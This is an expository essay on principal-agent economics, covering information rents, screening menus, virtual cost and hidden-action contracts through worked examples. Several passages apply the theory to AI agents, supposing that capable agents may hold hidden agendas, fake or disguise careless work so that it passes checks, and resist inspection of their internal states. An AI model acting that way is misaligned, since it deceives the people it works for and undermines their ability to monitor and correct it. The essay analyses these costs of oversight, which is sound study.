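# Information rents and the cost of governing better-informed agents by incentives

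## What an information rent is

An information rent is what an agent earns, above its costs and above what it could get elsewhere, because it knows something that the party hiring it does not. The term comes from the economics of delegation, in which one party, the principal, wants a task done and sets the terms, and another, the agent, carries it out and may have aims of its own. A landlord is principal to a tenant farmer, who alone sees what the weather did to the field. A defence ministry is principal to the firm that builds its aircraft, and only the firm knows what they cost to build. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined the relationship as a contract under which the principal hires the agent to perform a service and gives it some authority to decide.

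Delegating a task costs the principal nothing in itself. Laffont and Martimort (2001) show in *The Theory of Incentives I*, the draft of their textbook *The Theory of Incentives* (2002), that a principal who knew the agent's cost would pay exactly that cost and order the right amount of work. The principal would do as well as if it did the job itself with the agent's skills. This holds even if the agent's aims conflict with the principal's. Delegation becomes costly only when their aims conflict and the agent also has information that the principal lacks.

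*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which applies this theory to making AI systems act on human values, goes further and calls conflicting aims neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem. Laffont and Martimort's textbook agrees that conflicting aims are not sufficient but treats them as necessary, since they say hidden conduct would be no issue if the two sides had the same objective.

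### The vocabulary

Private information comes in two kinds. Hidden knowledge means facts that the agent has and the principal lacks, such as the true cost of a job. Hidden action means conduct that the principal cannot observe, such as how hard the agent works. The older names, adverse selection and moral hazard, come from insurance, and Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, thought they fitted only special cases. Arrow's best example of hidden action is the physician. Patients go to a physician because the physician knows more than they do, and for the same reason they cannot check how diligent the physician has been. Adam Smith noted another case in 1776. French landowners complained that their sharecroppers used the owner's cattle for haulage, where the sharecropper kept the whole profit, rather than for cultivation, where the owner took a share.

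Hidden action is a problem only when luck also affects the outcome. Otherwise the principal could infer the agent's action from the outcome. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains that the principal cannot be sure what produced a good or bad outcome when luck is involved, and so has to base payments on outcomes instead of actions.

The principal's offer must satisfy two conditions. The participation constraint requires the offer to give the agent at least its outside option, which is what the agent would get by refusing. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by being honest, or by working well, as by any alternative the contract leaves open. The first best is the total gain available if the principal could see everything, and the second best is the best outcome the principal can reach given what it cannot see.

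Many settings add limited liability, a limit on how much the agent can lose, which matters a great deal for hidden action. Laffont and Martimort show that if the agent is risk-neutral, caring only about its average pay, and the principal can fine it for bad results, the principal can get full effort for no more than the effort costs, without observing any of it. If fines are ruled out, the principal can only use rewards and has to pay more than the effort costs. "Agency rent" covers both this excess and the information rent.

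### A worked example

A project is worth 20 to the principal. The agent's cost of doing it is either 2 or 6, with equal odds. The agent knows which, and the principal knows only the odds. The agent's outside option is zero, and the principal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

A principal who could see the cost would pay 2 in one case and 6 in the other. The average cost is 4, so the first best is 16, and the principal would keep all of it.

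Without that knowledge, asking the agent does not help, because an agent with a cost of 2 that is told its costs will be covered does best to report a cost of 6. Any offer good enough for the high-cost agent is also open to the low-cost agent, which then keeps the difference of 4. So the principal in effect has to pick one price, and only 6 and 2 are worth considering. At a price of 6, both kinds of agent accept and the principal keeps 14 for certain. The low-cost agent earns 4 above its cost and the high-cost agent earns nothing, so the expected rent is 2. The principal chooses to pay 6, because at a price of 2 only the low-cost agent accepts, and the principal gets 18 half the time, or 9 on average.

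The principal holds all the bargaining power here, since it makes the only offer and the agent cannot haggle. This bears on whether agency rents are just monopoly rents, a question a commenter put to Carlier and Davidson (2020) about *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. Competition between agents would push the price down, but the rent in this example exists because the principal doesn't know the agent's cost. It would vanish if the principal learned the cost, however few agents there were. The commenter also pointed to a standard model with clashing interests and poor monitoring in which the agent earns no rent, and Carlier and Davidson softened their text from saying that AI agents will get some rents to saying that they could.

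The rent also depends on what the agent knows when it signs. Suppose the agent has to accept before it learns its own cost. The principal can then offer a price of 6 and charge an entry fee of 2. The agent breaks even on average, so it accepts if it is risk-neutral, and the principal keeps the full 16. But an agent that then discovers its cost is 6 loses 2, and limited liability can block the arrangement for this reason. Laffont and Martimort show that the agent must be able to bear a loss at least as large as the expected rent, which is 2 here.

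If the possible costs are instead 0 and 8, and the agent again knows its cost from the start, the average cost is still 4 and the first best is still 16. The principal offers 8 and keeps 12, since offering 0 would bring in only 10. The expected rent doubles to 4 only because the principal is more uncertain about the cost. The worth of the project does not affect the rent as long as the principal wants the work done at either cost. With costs of 2 or 6, a project worth 200 would leave the agent the same expected rent of 2.

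The outcome is different if the project has a low value, say 8, and the cost is again 2 or 6. The work is still worth doing in both cases, for a gain of 6 or 2, so the first best averages 4. A price of 6 would leave the principal only 2. A price of 2 leaves the principal 6 half the time, or 3 on average, so the principal offers 2. The principal then pays no rent, but half the time the work is not done, even though it is worth more than it would cost.

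Laffont and Martimort call this shut-down, and they find that it is worthwhile when the expected rent saved exceeds the expected gain given up. Here the principal saves 2 and gives up 1. With these costs, the principal pays the rent if the project is worth more than 10 and forgoes the expensive half of the work if it is worth less.

| Project worth | Possible costs | Price offered | First best | Principal keeps | Agent's expected rent | Gain lost on work not done |
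| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 or 6 | 6 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 or 8 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 or 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

### Rent, distortion and monitoring

A distortion is worthwhile work that a principal gives up to pay less rent. In each row of the table, the last three columns add up to the first best, so the principal's loss from ignorance is rent plus distortion. The third principal loses a quarter of the available gain, though it would seem to have no problem if we looked only at rents.

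The principal loses from both rent and distortion, but rent is a transfer to the agent, whereas nobody receives what is lost to distortion. Laffont and Martimort note that a planner who gave both parties equal weight would ignore rents and look only at whether the right work got done.

The choice in the example is all-or-nothing because the project is indivisible. Where the amount can vary, principals distort it by degrees. Arrow works through the case of a public utility that cannot tell heavy users from light ones. The customers are the agents here, since they know their own demand. Slightly trimming the package meant for light users costs the utility almost no profit, and it makes that package less tempting to heavy users, who will then pay noticeably more for their own. Some trimming therefore always raises profit, and the general formula in screening theory gives the best amount.

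A principal can also pay to find out the agent's cost. Knowing it for certain would be worth 2 to the principal in the first row of the table, 4 in the second, and 1 in the third. Suppose an inspection costs 1.5. The principal in the first row should buy it, and would then pay no rent, give up no work, and keep 14.5 of the 16. The total loss has to include spending on monitoring, because counting only rent and distortion would miss the 1.5 and show no loss.

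Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on "bonding" (guarantees that it will not harm the principal, or will compensate it), and the residual loss from decisions that still differ from those best for the principal. These categories do not match rent and distortion exactly. Rent has no separate category, and "monitoring" includes budget limits, operating rules and even pay policies, so a figure for agency costs in their sense is not a figure for rents.

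The theory paper *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) divides the principal's cost in another way, into an information rent, a rent connected with verification, and the cost of inducing good hidden actions. It finds that solving one of these problems does not generally restore the first best. For example, a principal that learns everything the agent knows may still be unable to see what the agent does.

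### Knowledge, ability and outside options

People who worry about agents surpassing their principals usually say the agents are becoming more capable, or smarter. That can mean that an agent knows more, can do more, or has better alternatives to the deal. Only superior knowledge produces an information rent in the strict sense.

Ability alone does not earn an agent a rent. Suppose a new agent can do the project worth 20 at a cost of 1, and everyone knows it. The principal offers 1 and keeps 19, so the agent earns no rent even though it is better at the job than either of the earlier agents. Ability can still raise rents indirectly. If the principal cannot tell how able an agent is, ability is hidden knowledge and the range of possible costs widens, as it did in the move from 2 or 6 to 0 or 8. An abler agent may also have more ways to misbehave unseen, which is hidden action.

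The participation constraint requires that an agent earn at least as much as its outside option. Laffont and Martimort call the assumption that every agent has the same outside option debatable, since agents who are more productive in one job tend to have better offers elsewhere. In the earlier example, the project is worth 20 and costs the agent either 2 or 6. If the low-cost agent could make 3 elsewhere and the high-cost agent could make nothing, a price of 6 would still attract both. The low-cost agent would still earn 4 above its cost, but 3 of that would only match its other offer, so its information rent would be 1.

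If the other offer rises to 5, the principal has to pay 7 to attract the low-cost agent. That agent now collects 5 above its cost but earns no information rent, because it would have had 5 anyway. The high-cost agent, which the principal cannot tell apart from it, also collects 7 for work that costs it 6, so it now earns the rent. The high-cost agent is now tempted to pass for the low-cost one, rather than the reverse, which economists call countervailing incentives. The principal keeps 13, compared with 14 in the original example, even though the expected information rent has fallen from 2 to 0.5. High pay is therefore poor evidence of a high information rent, since an agent may be expensive mainly because it has a good alternative.

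### The question about AI

Researchers disagree about how far this theory fits AI systems. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it, along with the law of agency, as a framework for systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the reward that a designer specifies for a system to an incomplete contract, and cites experiments in which language models choose much as textbook economic agents would. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead holds that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent, which leaves monitoring and built-in constraints. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though it expects this to change once agents act for many people and organisations. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent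 Problems* (2026) doubts that engineers could eliminate hidden knowledge by looking inside the system, arguing that monitoring is costly and that even a full view of an agent's internal states would not reliably show its intent.

Where incentives do have some influence on AI agents, the question is whether rent, distortion and monitoring together take a modest share of the gains from delegation or use them up. With a project worth 20, the principal lost an eighth of the first best by not knowing the agent's cost when that cost was 2 or 6, and a quarter when it was 0 or 8. An AI agent that knows and can do far more than the people who give it tasks should make delegation more valuable, but it may also widen the range of things they cannot see. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to a scenario of Paul Christiano's, Robin Hanson thought it plausible that rents would grow roughly in step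 with the value of the work. If they grow faster, the share lost could rise as agents become more capable.

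## Screening theory: how much a hidden cost lets an agent keep

Whether an agent's rent outgrows the value of its work depends on how much its principal does not know. Economists worked out this relationship in screening theory, in which a principal offers a menu of contracts and learns what the agent knows from the contract it picks. The method goes back to James Mirrlees's 1971 analysis of income tax. A government sees what people earn but not what they could earn, so an able person can always work less and pay the tax meant for someone less able.

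Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied the method to a monopoly whose costs the regulator does not know. The firm reports its cost, and a rule sets its price and subsidy based on the report. The regulator chooses the rule to maximise a weighted sum of the firm's profit and consumer surplus (what the product is worth to consumers minus what they pay). The rule must leave the firm with at least zero profit (the participation constraint) and no reason to lie about its cost (the incentive constraint).

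### How the rent adds up

In a simple case, a principal buys units of work and gives no weight to the agent's profit. The agent's cost per unit is 1, 2 or 3, with equal odds. Economists call each possible cost a type. The principal orders 10 units from an agent that reports a cost of 1, 8 units from one that reports 2, and 6 units from one that reports 3.

The principal pays 18 to the cost-3 type for 6 units, which just covers its cost of 3 per unit. The cost-2 type could claim a cost of 3, make the same 6 units for 12, and keep 6. Its own contract has to leave it at least 6, so the principal pays it 22 for 8 units that cost 16. The cost-1 type could take that contract, make 8 units for 8, and keep 14. The principal has to match this too, so it pays the cost-1 type 24 for 10 units that cost 10.

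The cost-1 type's rent of 14 is the sum of the 8 units and the 6 units that the principal orders from the two higher-cost types, multiplied by the cost gap of 1. The same reasoning works when the cost θ can fall anywhere in a range. An agent that exaggerates its cost by a tiny amount gains that amount on every unit it then has to make. Its rent must therefore rise by that much with each tiny step down in cost, starting from zero for the highest-cost type. Adding up the steps gives

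U(θ) = ∫ q(s) ds, from θ to the highest possible cost,

where U(θ) is the rent of type θ and q(s) is the output the principal orders from type s. The agent's own output does not appear in the formula. Its rent depends entirely on how much the principal orders from agents less efficient than itself, so the principal can reduce the rent only by ordering less from them.

### Virtual cost

How much less the principal should order depends on how much each extra unit adds to rents as well as what it costs to make. One more unit from the cost-3 type costs 3 to make and raises the rents of the cost-1 and cost-2 types by 1 each. Since the three types are equally likely, the principal loses as much on average as if the unit had cost 5. One more unit from the cost-2 type raises only the cost-1 type's rent, so it effectively costs 3. One more unit from the cost-1 type raises nobody's rent and costs 1.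 These figures of 1, 3 and 5 are the types' virtual costs.

Suppose the first unit is worth 10.5 to the principal and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The principal should keep ordering until the next unit is worth less than its virtual cost, which gives the orders above.

| Cost per unit | Virtual cost | Units a fully informed principal orders | Units ordered | Payment | Rent |
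| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 22 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 18 | 0 |

If the principal ordered 10, 9 and 8 units without seeing the costs, the average rent would be 8.3. Cutting the orders to 10, 8 and 6 lowers the rent to 6.7 but gives up an average net gain of 0.8 from the units no longer ordered. The principal keeps 33.3, which is 82% of the first best of 40.8.

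When costs vary continuously, the virtual cost of type θ is θ + F(θ)/f(θ), where F(θ) is the probability that the agent's cost is below θ and f(θ) is the probability density at θ. If the principal orders more from type θ, it must pay more rent to every type with a lower cost, so F(θ) measures how likely it is to pay the extra rent and f(θ) measures how likely it is to get the extra work. F is zero at the lowest cost, so that type's virtual cost equals its true cost and the principal orders the efficient amount from it. Every other type has a virtual cost above its true cost and produces less than the efficient amount. The formula gives the best menu as long as virtual cost rises with true cost. Where it does not, the principal has to offer the same contract to a range of types.

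Virtual cost also explains why the principal in the earlier example hired the high-cost agent only for projects worth more than 10. An agent's cost for a single project was 2 or 6 with equal odds, so the high-cost agent's virtual cost was 6 plus the gap of 4.

A regulator distorts prices less if it gives weight to the firm's profit. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) sets out Baron and Myerson's model with two possible costs. If those are 2 and 6 per unit and equally likely, the high-cost firm's price is 10 when the regulator gives profit no weight, 8 when it gives profit half the weight of consumer surplus, and the true cost of 6 when it weighs the two equally. The low-cost firm earns a rent of 4 on each unit that the high-cost firm would have sold, so its rent is largest when the regulator does not distort the price. *Jean Tirole* (2014),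 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Tirole's economics prize, explains that governments rarely accept such rents because they usually care who gets the money and because the taxes that pay for subsidies damage the economy.

### When the principal sees the final cost

Baron and Myerson took the firm's cost as fixed, so their model excludes waste and cost overruns. In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) let the manager reduce the cost by working harder. The regulator sees the project's final cost, but can't tell from this alone whether a low cost came from a diligent manager or an easy job. Effort is a hidden action, but a regulator who knew how difficult the job was could work out the effort from the final cost.

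Suppose a project's inherent cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 10.5, and a manager who reduces it by e bears a personal burden of e²/2. The ideal reduction is 1, because beyond that the added burden exceeds the added saving. A regulator who could see everything would pay 9.75 on average.

Reimbursing the firm for whatever it spends leaves no rent, but the manager then has no reason to make an effort, and the average bill is 10.25. A fixed price of 10 gives every manager the full incentive to save, but it leaves a firm with the easiest job a rent of 0.5, and the average rent is 0.25. The best menu costs the regulator 9.96 on average. A firm that reports an inherent cost of 10 pays for any overrun and keeps any saving, while a firm that reports 10.5 pays or keeps only half. The firm with the hardest job therefore makes half the ideal effort, but a firm with an easy job gains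 less by pretending the job is hard, because it would keep only part of what it saved.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe this as a trade-off between getting firms to reveal information and getting them to produce efficiently. Under the best contract in their model, the regulator pays a lump sum and covers a constant fraction of each cost overrun. Armstrong and Sappington point out that being able to observe costs changes what the regulator distorts to limit rents. In Baron and Myerson's model, where the regulator cannot observe costs, it sets the price above cost, while in Laffont and Tirole's it sets the price equal to the realised cost and lets that cost be too high.

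In this example, the best menu saves less than half a percent compared with the fixed price. Most of the avoidable loss comes from reimbursing costs in full, even though that arrangement pays the agent no rent.

### How the rent scales

To see how rent changes with the principal's ignorance, take a single project worth 1, with a cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and w. F(θ)/f(θ) is then θ, so the virtual cost is twice the true cost. The principal therefore wants the work done only if the true cost is below 0.5, and it can ensure this by offering a price of 0.5. If w is below 0.5, a price of w is enough to attract every type.

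| Highest possible cost (w) | Price offered | First best | Principal keeps | Agent's expected rent | Gain lost on work not done | Principal's share of first best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 50% |

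The expected rent rises with w until w reaches 0.5, then falls. It is 0.125 both when w is 0.25 and when w is 1, but the principal keeps 86% of the first best when w is 0.25 and only half when w is 1.

The principal's share falls to half when w reaches 1 and stays there. Widening the range further only adds costs greater than the project's value, at which even a fully informed principal would not want the work, so the first best, the rent and the principal's gain all shrink in the same proportion.

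Doubling both the value of the project and the spread of costs doubles every amount in the table and leaves the shares unchanged. A project worth 1 with a cost of up to 0.5 gives a rent of 0.25, and a project worth 2 with a cost of up to 1 gives a rent of 0.5. The principal keeps 67% in both cases. If only the value doubles, the principal's share rises from 67% to 86%. If only the spread doubles, it falls to 50%. A bigger task therefore does not by itself raise the share the principal loses. Hanson's guess that rents would grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work holds in this model if the principal's uncertainty about costs grows at the same rate as that value.

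### Gains with a long tail

The floor of one half comes from the assumption that every cost in the range is equally likely. Other distributions leave the principal with much less.

Suppose the gain from delegating is at least 1 and at most H, and the chance that it is at least x is 1/x for every x in between. The agent knows the gain. The principal can only demand some amount for itself and let the agent keep the rest. A demand of 1 always succeeds and a demand of 10 succeeds one time in 10, so every demand from 1 to H yields 1 on average. The first best is the average gain, 1 + ln H. At H = 1,000 this is 7.9, so the principal keeps about 13% of it.

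When only one number is hidden, no scheme does better for the principal than the best single demand. *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) traces this result to Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions. The value the principal fails to capture can all go to the agent as rent, or it can all be lost to distortion because work goes undone. If the principal demands 1, the work always gets done and the agent's rent averages 6.9. If it demands 1,000, the agent earns no rent, but the work gets done only one time in 1,000 and the 6.9 is lost.

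The principal's share falls slowly as the range widens, from 30% at H = 10 to 13% at H = 1,000 and 7% at H = 1,000,000. Its absolute return is the same whether the agent's largest possible gain is ten or a million.

*On the Ratio of Revenue to Welfare in Single-Parameter Mechanism Design* (Kleinberg and Yuan, 2013) studies the same problem for a seller who cannot see buyers' valuations. The seller is the principal, its revenue is what the principal keeps, and the total value to the buyers is the first best. The paper's results confirm both of the cases above. A valuation equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 yields revenue of 1/4 against an average value of 1/2, the 50% in the table. The 1/x distribution with no upper limit yields revenue of 1 against an infinite average value. Kleinberg and Yuan describe distributions of this kind as essentially the only ones a seller must rule out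 to be sure of a substantial share.

The principal's share depends heavily on how thick the tail is. If the chance of a gain of at least x is 1/x² instead of 1/x, the principal keeps half even with no upper limit on the gain. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, it keeps 9%. To predict its share, the principal therefore needs to know how likely extreme gains are, but it has seen few of them.

Kleinberg and Yuan call a distribution of buyer values c-bounded if the average value is at most c times the revenue from the best single price. With one buyer whose distribution is c-bounded, the seller gets at least 1/c of the total value by definition. They prove that the same guarantee holds for any number of buyers if the seller can turn buyers away individually and the distributions meet a condition on their shape, as most commonly used distributions do.

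If the seller can only serve everyone or no one, the share of the total value it can collect shrinks as the number of buyers grows. With 100 buyers whose valuations each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best scheme collects only about 5%. One buyer's report rarely changes whether the group is served, so each buyer can understate their valuation at little risk.

### Several hidden facts

An agent usually knows more than one thing that its principal does not. Rochet and Stole (2003), in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, observe that most applications of screening theory assume a single hidden dimension, largely to make the problem solvable. Types that differ in one hidden number can be ranked from best to worst, and in the examples above the principal only had to stop each type from imitating its neighbour. There may be no such ranking when several numbers are hidden, and a type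 may be tempted to imitate many others.

A second hidden fact sometimes helps the principal. Armstrong and Sappington consider a firm that privately knows both its running cost per unit and its fixed cost, where a lower running cost always comes with a higher fixed cost. Suppose the running cost is 2 or 6, consumers buy 10 units at a price of 2 and 5 units at a price of 6, and the fixed cost is 30 higher when the running cost is low. A low-cost firm that claimed to have high running costs would gain 20 on its 5 units but lose 30 in compensation for its fixed cost. A high-cost firm that claimed to have low running costs would gain 30 in compensation but lose 40 on its 10 units. Neither firm gains by lying, so the regulator gets the first best without paying rent.

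That result depends on a strict link between the two hidden costs. Hart and Nisan studied the general case, in which a seller offers two or more goods to a buyer who privately knows what each is worth to them. If there are two goods and their values are independent, pricing them separately earns at least 62% of the best possible revenue. If the values may be correlated, then for any percentage, however small, there are cases in which separate prices, a single price for the bundle, or even the best combination of the two earns less than that percentage of the best possible revenue.

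Such menus are too short. Suppose that 99% of the time a buyer wants only good A, worth 1 to it, and 1% of the time wants only good B, worth 100. A seller that sets one price for the bundle earns 1, whether it charges 1 or 100. A seller that charges 1 for A and 100 for B earns 1.99. In Hart and Nisan's harder cases, the best menus also include lotteries, in which the buyer pays for a chance of receiving a good. In these cases, no fixed number of menu entries guarantees any positive fraction of the best revenue.

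The percentages understate the seller's loss because Hart and Nisan compare simple menus with the best possible menu, which may itself fall well short of the first best.

The seller can do much better if it knows a minimum and maximum for the value of each good. With two goods, a menu can then come as close as the seller likes to the best revenue, and the number of entries it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the two limits. Hart and Nisan add that the number of entries has to grow exponentially with the number of goods. A principal whose agent has many separate pieces of hidden knowledge might therefore lose most of what it could have gained because the right menu is too long to write.

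### Menus of statistical tests

In the examples so far, the principal obtained information by giving up money or leaving worthwhile work undone. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, found a setting in which sorting agents by type leaves the principal almost no worse off than offering a single contract. Their principal is a regulator that approves or rejects proposals, such as new drugs, based on trial evidence. Each firm has private knowledge of how likely its drug is to work. The regulator would like to apply a lenient standard to promising drugs and a strict one to doubtful drugs, but if it simply asked, every firm would call its drug promising.

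Instead the regulator offers a menu of contracts, each combining a standard of proof, a fee for entering the trial and a reward for approval. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the regulator wants at most a quarter of approved drugs to be useless, and the least promising drug it will consider has an 80% chance of being useless. The contract for that drug has a fee of 1.3, a reward of 100 and a standard so strict that an effective drug passes only about 5% of the time. Under these terms, the firm breaks even on average.

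A firm whose drug has even odds of working would earn about 1.4 from the same contract. The right standard for this drug is much looser, and the drug would pass it about 53% of the time if effective. By the paper's formulas, the regulator can pair that standard with a reward of about 13 and a fee of about 3.2, and the firm still earns 1.4 on average. The firm with the doubtful drug would still break even if it took this contract. At these terms every firm is indifferent between the two contracts, so a tiny adjustment would make each firm prefer the one meant for it.

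The regulator can therefore be as accurate as if it knew what the firms know, and the extra cost over offering everyone the strict contract can be as small as the regulator likes. Shi and colleagues explain that firms with better drugs receive much of their benefit as a looser standard, which the regulator wanted to give them anyway. In ordinary procurement, the principal bears the full cost of any extra pay the agent gets.

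Separating the firms costs almost nothing, but the information rent remains. The firm with even odds earns 1.4 more than it needs to take part, money that a regulator who knew its odds could have kept. When the adjustment is tiny, a firm also loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong contract, so slight carelessness could undo the sorting.

The result also requires that each firm's private knowledge can be summarized by a single probability, and that the regulator controls the fee, the reward and the standard. If the reward is fixed, as when a drug's market determines what approval is worth, separating the firms has a cost that the regulator cannot reduce to zero, although the market may bear it. Shi and colleagues also find that, under a fixed reward, a more powerful test, one more likely to detect that a drug works, increases the information rent. Such a test makes firms with promising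 drugs more likely to win approval even under the contract meant for doubtful ones, so the regulator has to leave these firms more rent to keep them from choosing that contract.

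## Hidden-action theory: harder checking, more options, higher pay

When drug firms had hidden knowledge and the reward for approval was fixed, a more powerful test raised their rent. With hidden action, a better test lowers the agent's rent, because the rent comes from the chance that bad work will pass.

### The price of good work

Suppose an agent can do a job carefully, at a cost of c, or carelessly, at no cost. The principal sees only whether the result looks good. Careful work looks good with probability p1 and careless work with probability p0. The agent has limited liability, so the principal can pay a bonus for a result that looks good but cannot fine the agent for one that looks bad.

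With a bonus of b, a careful agent earns p1·b − c on average and a careless one earns p0·b. Being careful pays at least as well only if b is at least c/(p1 − p0). Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010), in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, derive the same bonus for an agent that can either work or shirk. The principal's average payment is then p1·c/(p1 − p0). After subtracting the cost of the work, the agent keeps

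rent = p0·c/(p1 − p0),

which is what it could have earned by being careless. This is an agency rent but not an information rent, since the principal knows the agent's costs.

With c = 1 and p1 = 0.9, the rent depends on how easily careless work passes for careful work:

| Chance that careless work looks good (p0) | Bonus | Average payment | Agent's rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.11 | 1 | 0 |
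| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 18 | 17 |

The job and its cost are the same in every row. In the top row the principal wrongly rejects a tenth of all careful work but pays no rent, because careless work never passes. The same gap between probabilities appears in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), where the principal watches a physical system over time to test whether its operator has been making an effort. The closer the chances of passing with and without effort, the larger the operator's reward for passing has to be.

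A more capable agent may be better at disguising careless work, but it may also find careful work easier. If p0 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the cost of careful work falls from 1 to 0.1, the rent falls from 1.25 to 0.8. The rent would have risen if the cost had fallen by a factor of less than 6.4.

The principal may also decide that careful work is too expensive. Suppose careful work is worth 10 to the principal and careless work 2, but the difference shows only long after the agent has been paid. The first best is 9. With p0 at 0.5, the principal pays 2.25 for careful work and keeps 7.75. With p0 at 0.8, careful work would leave the principal only 1, so it pays nothing and accepts careless work worth 2. The agent then earns no rent, and 7 of the possible 9 is lost to distortion.

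### Selling the project to the agent

The rent disappears if the agent can bear large enough losses. With p0 at 0.8, the principal needs a gap of 10 between what the agent gets for a good-looking result and for a bad one, which it can create with a reward of 2 and a fine of 8. A careful agent then gets 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 on average, which just covers its cost. The fine equals the rent it replaces, so an agent that could lose only 3 would still keep a rent of 5.

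The principal could also sell the project outright to the agent. An agent that paid 9 for it would receive the full 10 from careful work and break even after its cost of 1. It would have no reason to be careless, and nobody would need to inspect the result. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen call this solution simple but unsatisfying in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), because a salesperson does not typically buy the company. A sale also works only if the buyer bears all the consequences of careless work, including any that appear years later.

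### What more options do

An agent may have more choices than careful and careless work. Suppose it can also fake the job at a cost of 0.5, and that faked work looks good 80% of the time, compared with 50% for careless work. To make careful work at least as attractive as faking, the bonus must now be 0.5/(0.9 − 0.8) = 5, which raises the rent from 1.25 to 3.5. A new way to cheat never lowers the cost of securing a given standard of work, and it raises that cost only if it is more tempting than the existing ways. New options can also help the principal if they include better ways of doing the job.

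Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2016), in *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability*, worked out how large the welfare loss can get as the number of options grows. They divide the first best by the total gain under the principal's preferred contract. That gain includes the agent's rent, so the ratio measures distortion. The ratio never exceeds the number of effort levels, so with four levels the parties achieve at least a quarter of the first best.

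The result assumes that both sides are risk-neutral and that three further conditions hold:

- Better outcomes are always stronger evidence of higher effort.
- Each further increase in the chance of the best outcome costs the agent at least as much, per percentage point, as the one before.
- As effort rises, the total gain climbs to a single peak and then falls.

Under these conditions, the cheapest contract pays a bonus only for the best possible outcome. The bonus for a given effort level leaves the agent indifferent between that level and the one below, so the agent's rent equals what it would earn at the lower level. Balmaceda and colleagues prove that this rent cannot exceed the total gain at the lower level. The principal therefore keeps at least the amount by which the higher level increases the total gain. With four levels, the largest such increase is at least a quarter of the first-best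 gain, so the principal can secure at least that much for itself by choosing the level that produces it.

The worst case occurs when all the increases are about equal. In the example below, which follows their construction, a success is worth 1,000 and a failure is worth nothing.

| Effort level | Chance of success | Expected value | Agent's cost | Total gain | Bonus for success | Principal keeps | Agent's rent |
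| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 900 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10% | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 990 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 100% | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 999 | 1 | 2.7 |

The principal keeps 1 at every level because the agent would take any further gain as rent. If the costs were slightly higher, the principal would strictly prefer the lowest level, and the parties would achieve a total gain of 1 out of a possible 3.7. If the chance of success rose 100-fold at each level instead of tenfold, the ratio of possible to achieved gain would be 3.97, close to the limit of 4.

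Such cases are very special, because small changes in cost alter the result. The agent's cost at the top level is 99.6% of the value of the work. If all the costs were 1% lower, the principal would order the top level and keep 11 of a possible 13.7, or 80%. If they were 1% higher, the top level would not be worthwhile for anyone, and the principal would keep 1 of a possible 1.8.

Balmaceda and colleagues show that, however many effort levels the agent has, the ratio cannot exceed 1 + ln r, where r is how many times likelier the best outcome is at the highest effort than at the lowest. In the table r is 1,000, so even with a million effort levels the ratio could not exceed about 7.9. The buyer whose value had a 1/x tail produced the same figure at H = 1,000 because in both cases every choice leaves the principal with the same amount. They also find that the ratio stays below 2 when the agent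 has many identical tasks and can do each one well or badly, even though this gives the agent many effort levels in total.

In the 2010 version of their paper, Balmaceda and colleagues interpret the number of effort levels as a measure of the agent's discretion and conclude that hidden action needs more care in jobs with more discretion. That conclusion is reasonable for worst cases, but it does not imply that agents with more discretion usually earn larger rents.

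The bounds also require the principal to pay for the same outcomes that it values. Under that condition, effort that hardly changes the outcome is hard to detect but also hardly matters. The earlier example did not meet the condition, since the principal paid for appearances and cared about something that showed up later. With only two options, the first best there was 9 and the parties achieved 2, a ratio of 4.5. With p0 at 0.85, the principal would have to pay 18 for careful work worth 10, so it would accept careless work instead, however little that was worth, and the ratio would have no limit. The cost of delegating to a very capable agent may therefore depend more on the gap between what looks good and what is good than on the number of things the agent can do.

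### Commissions and optimal contracts

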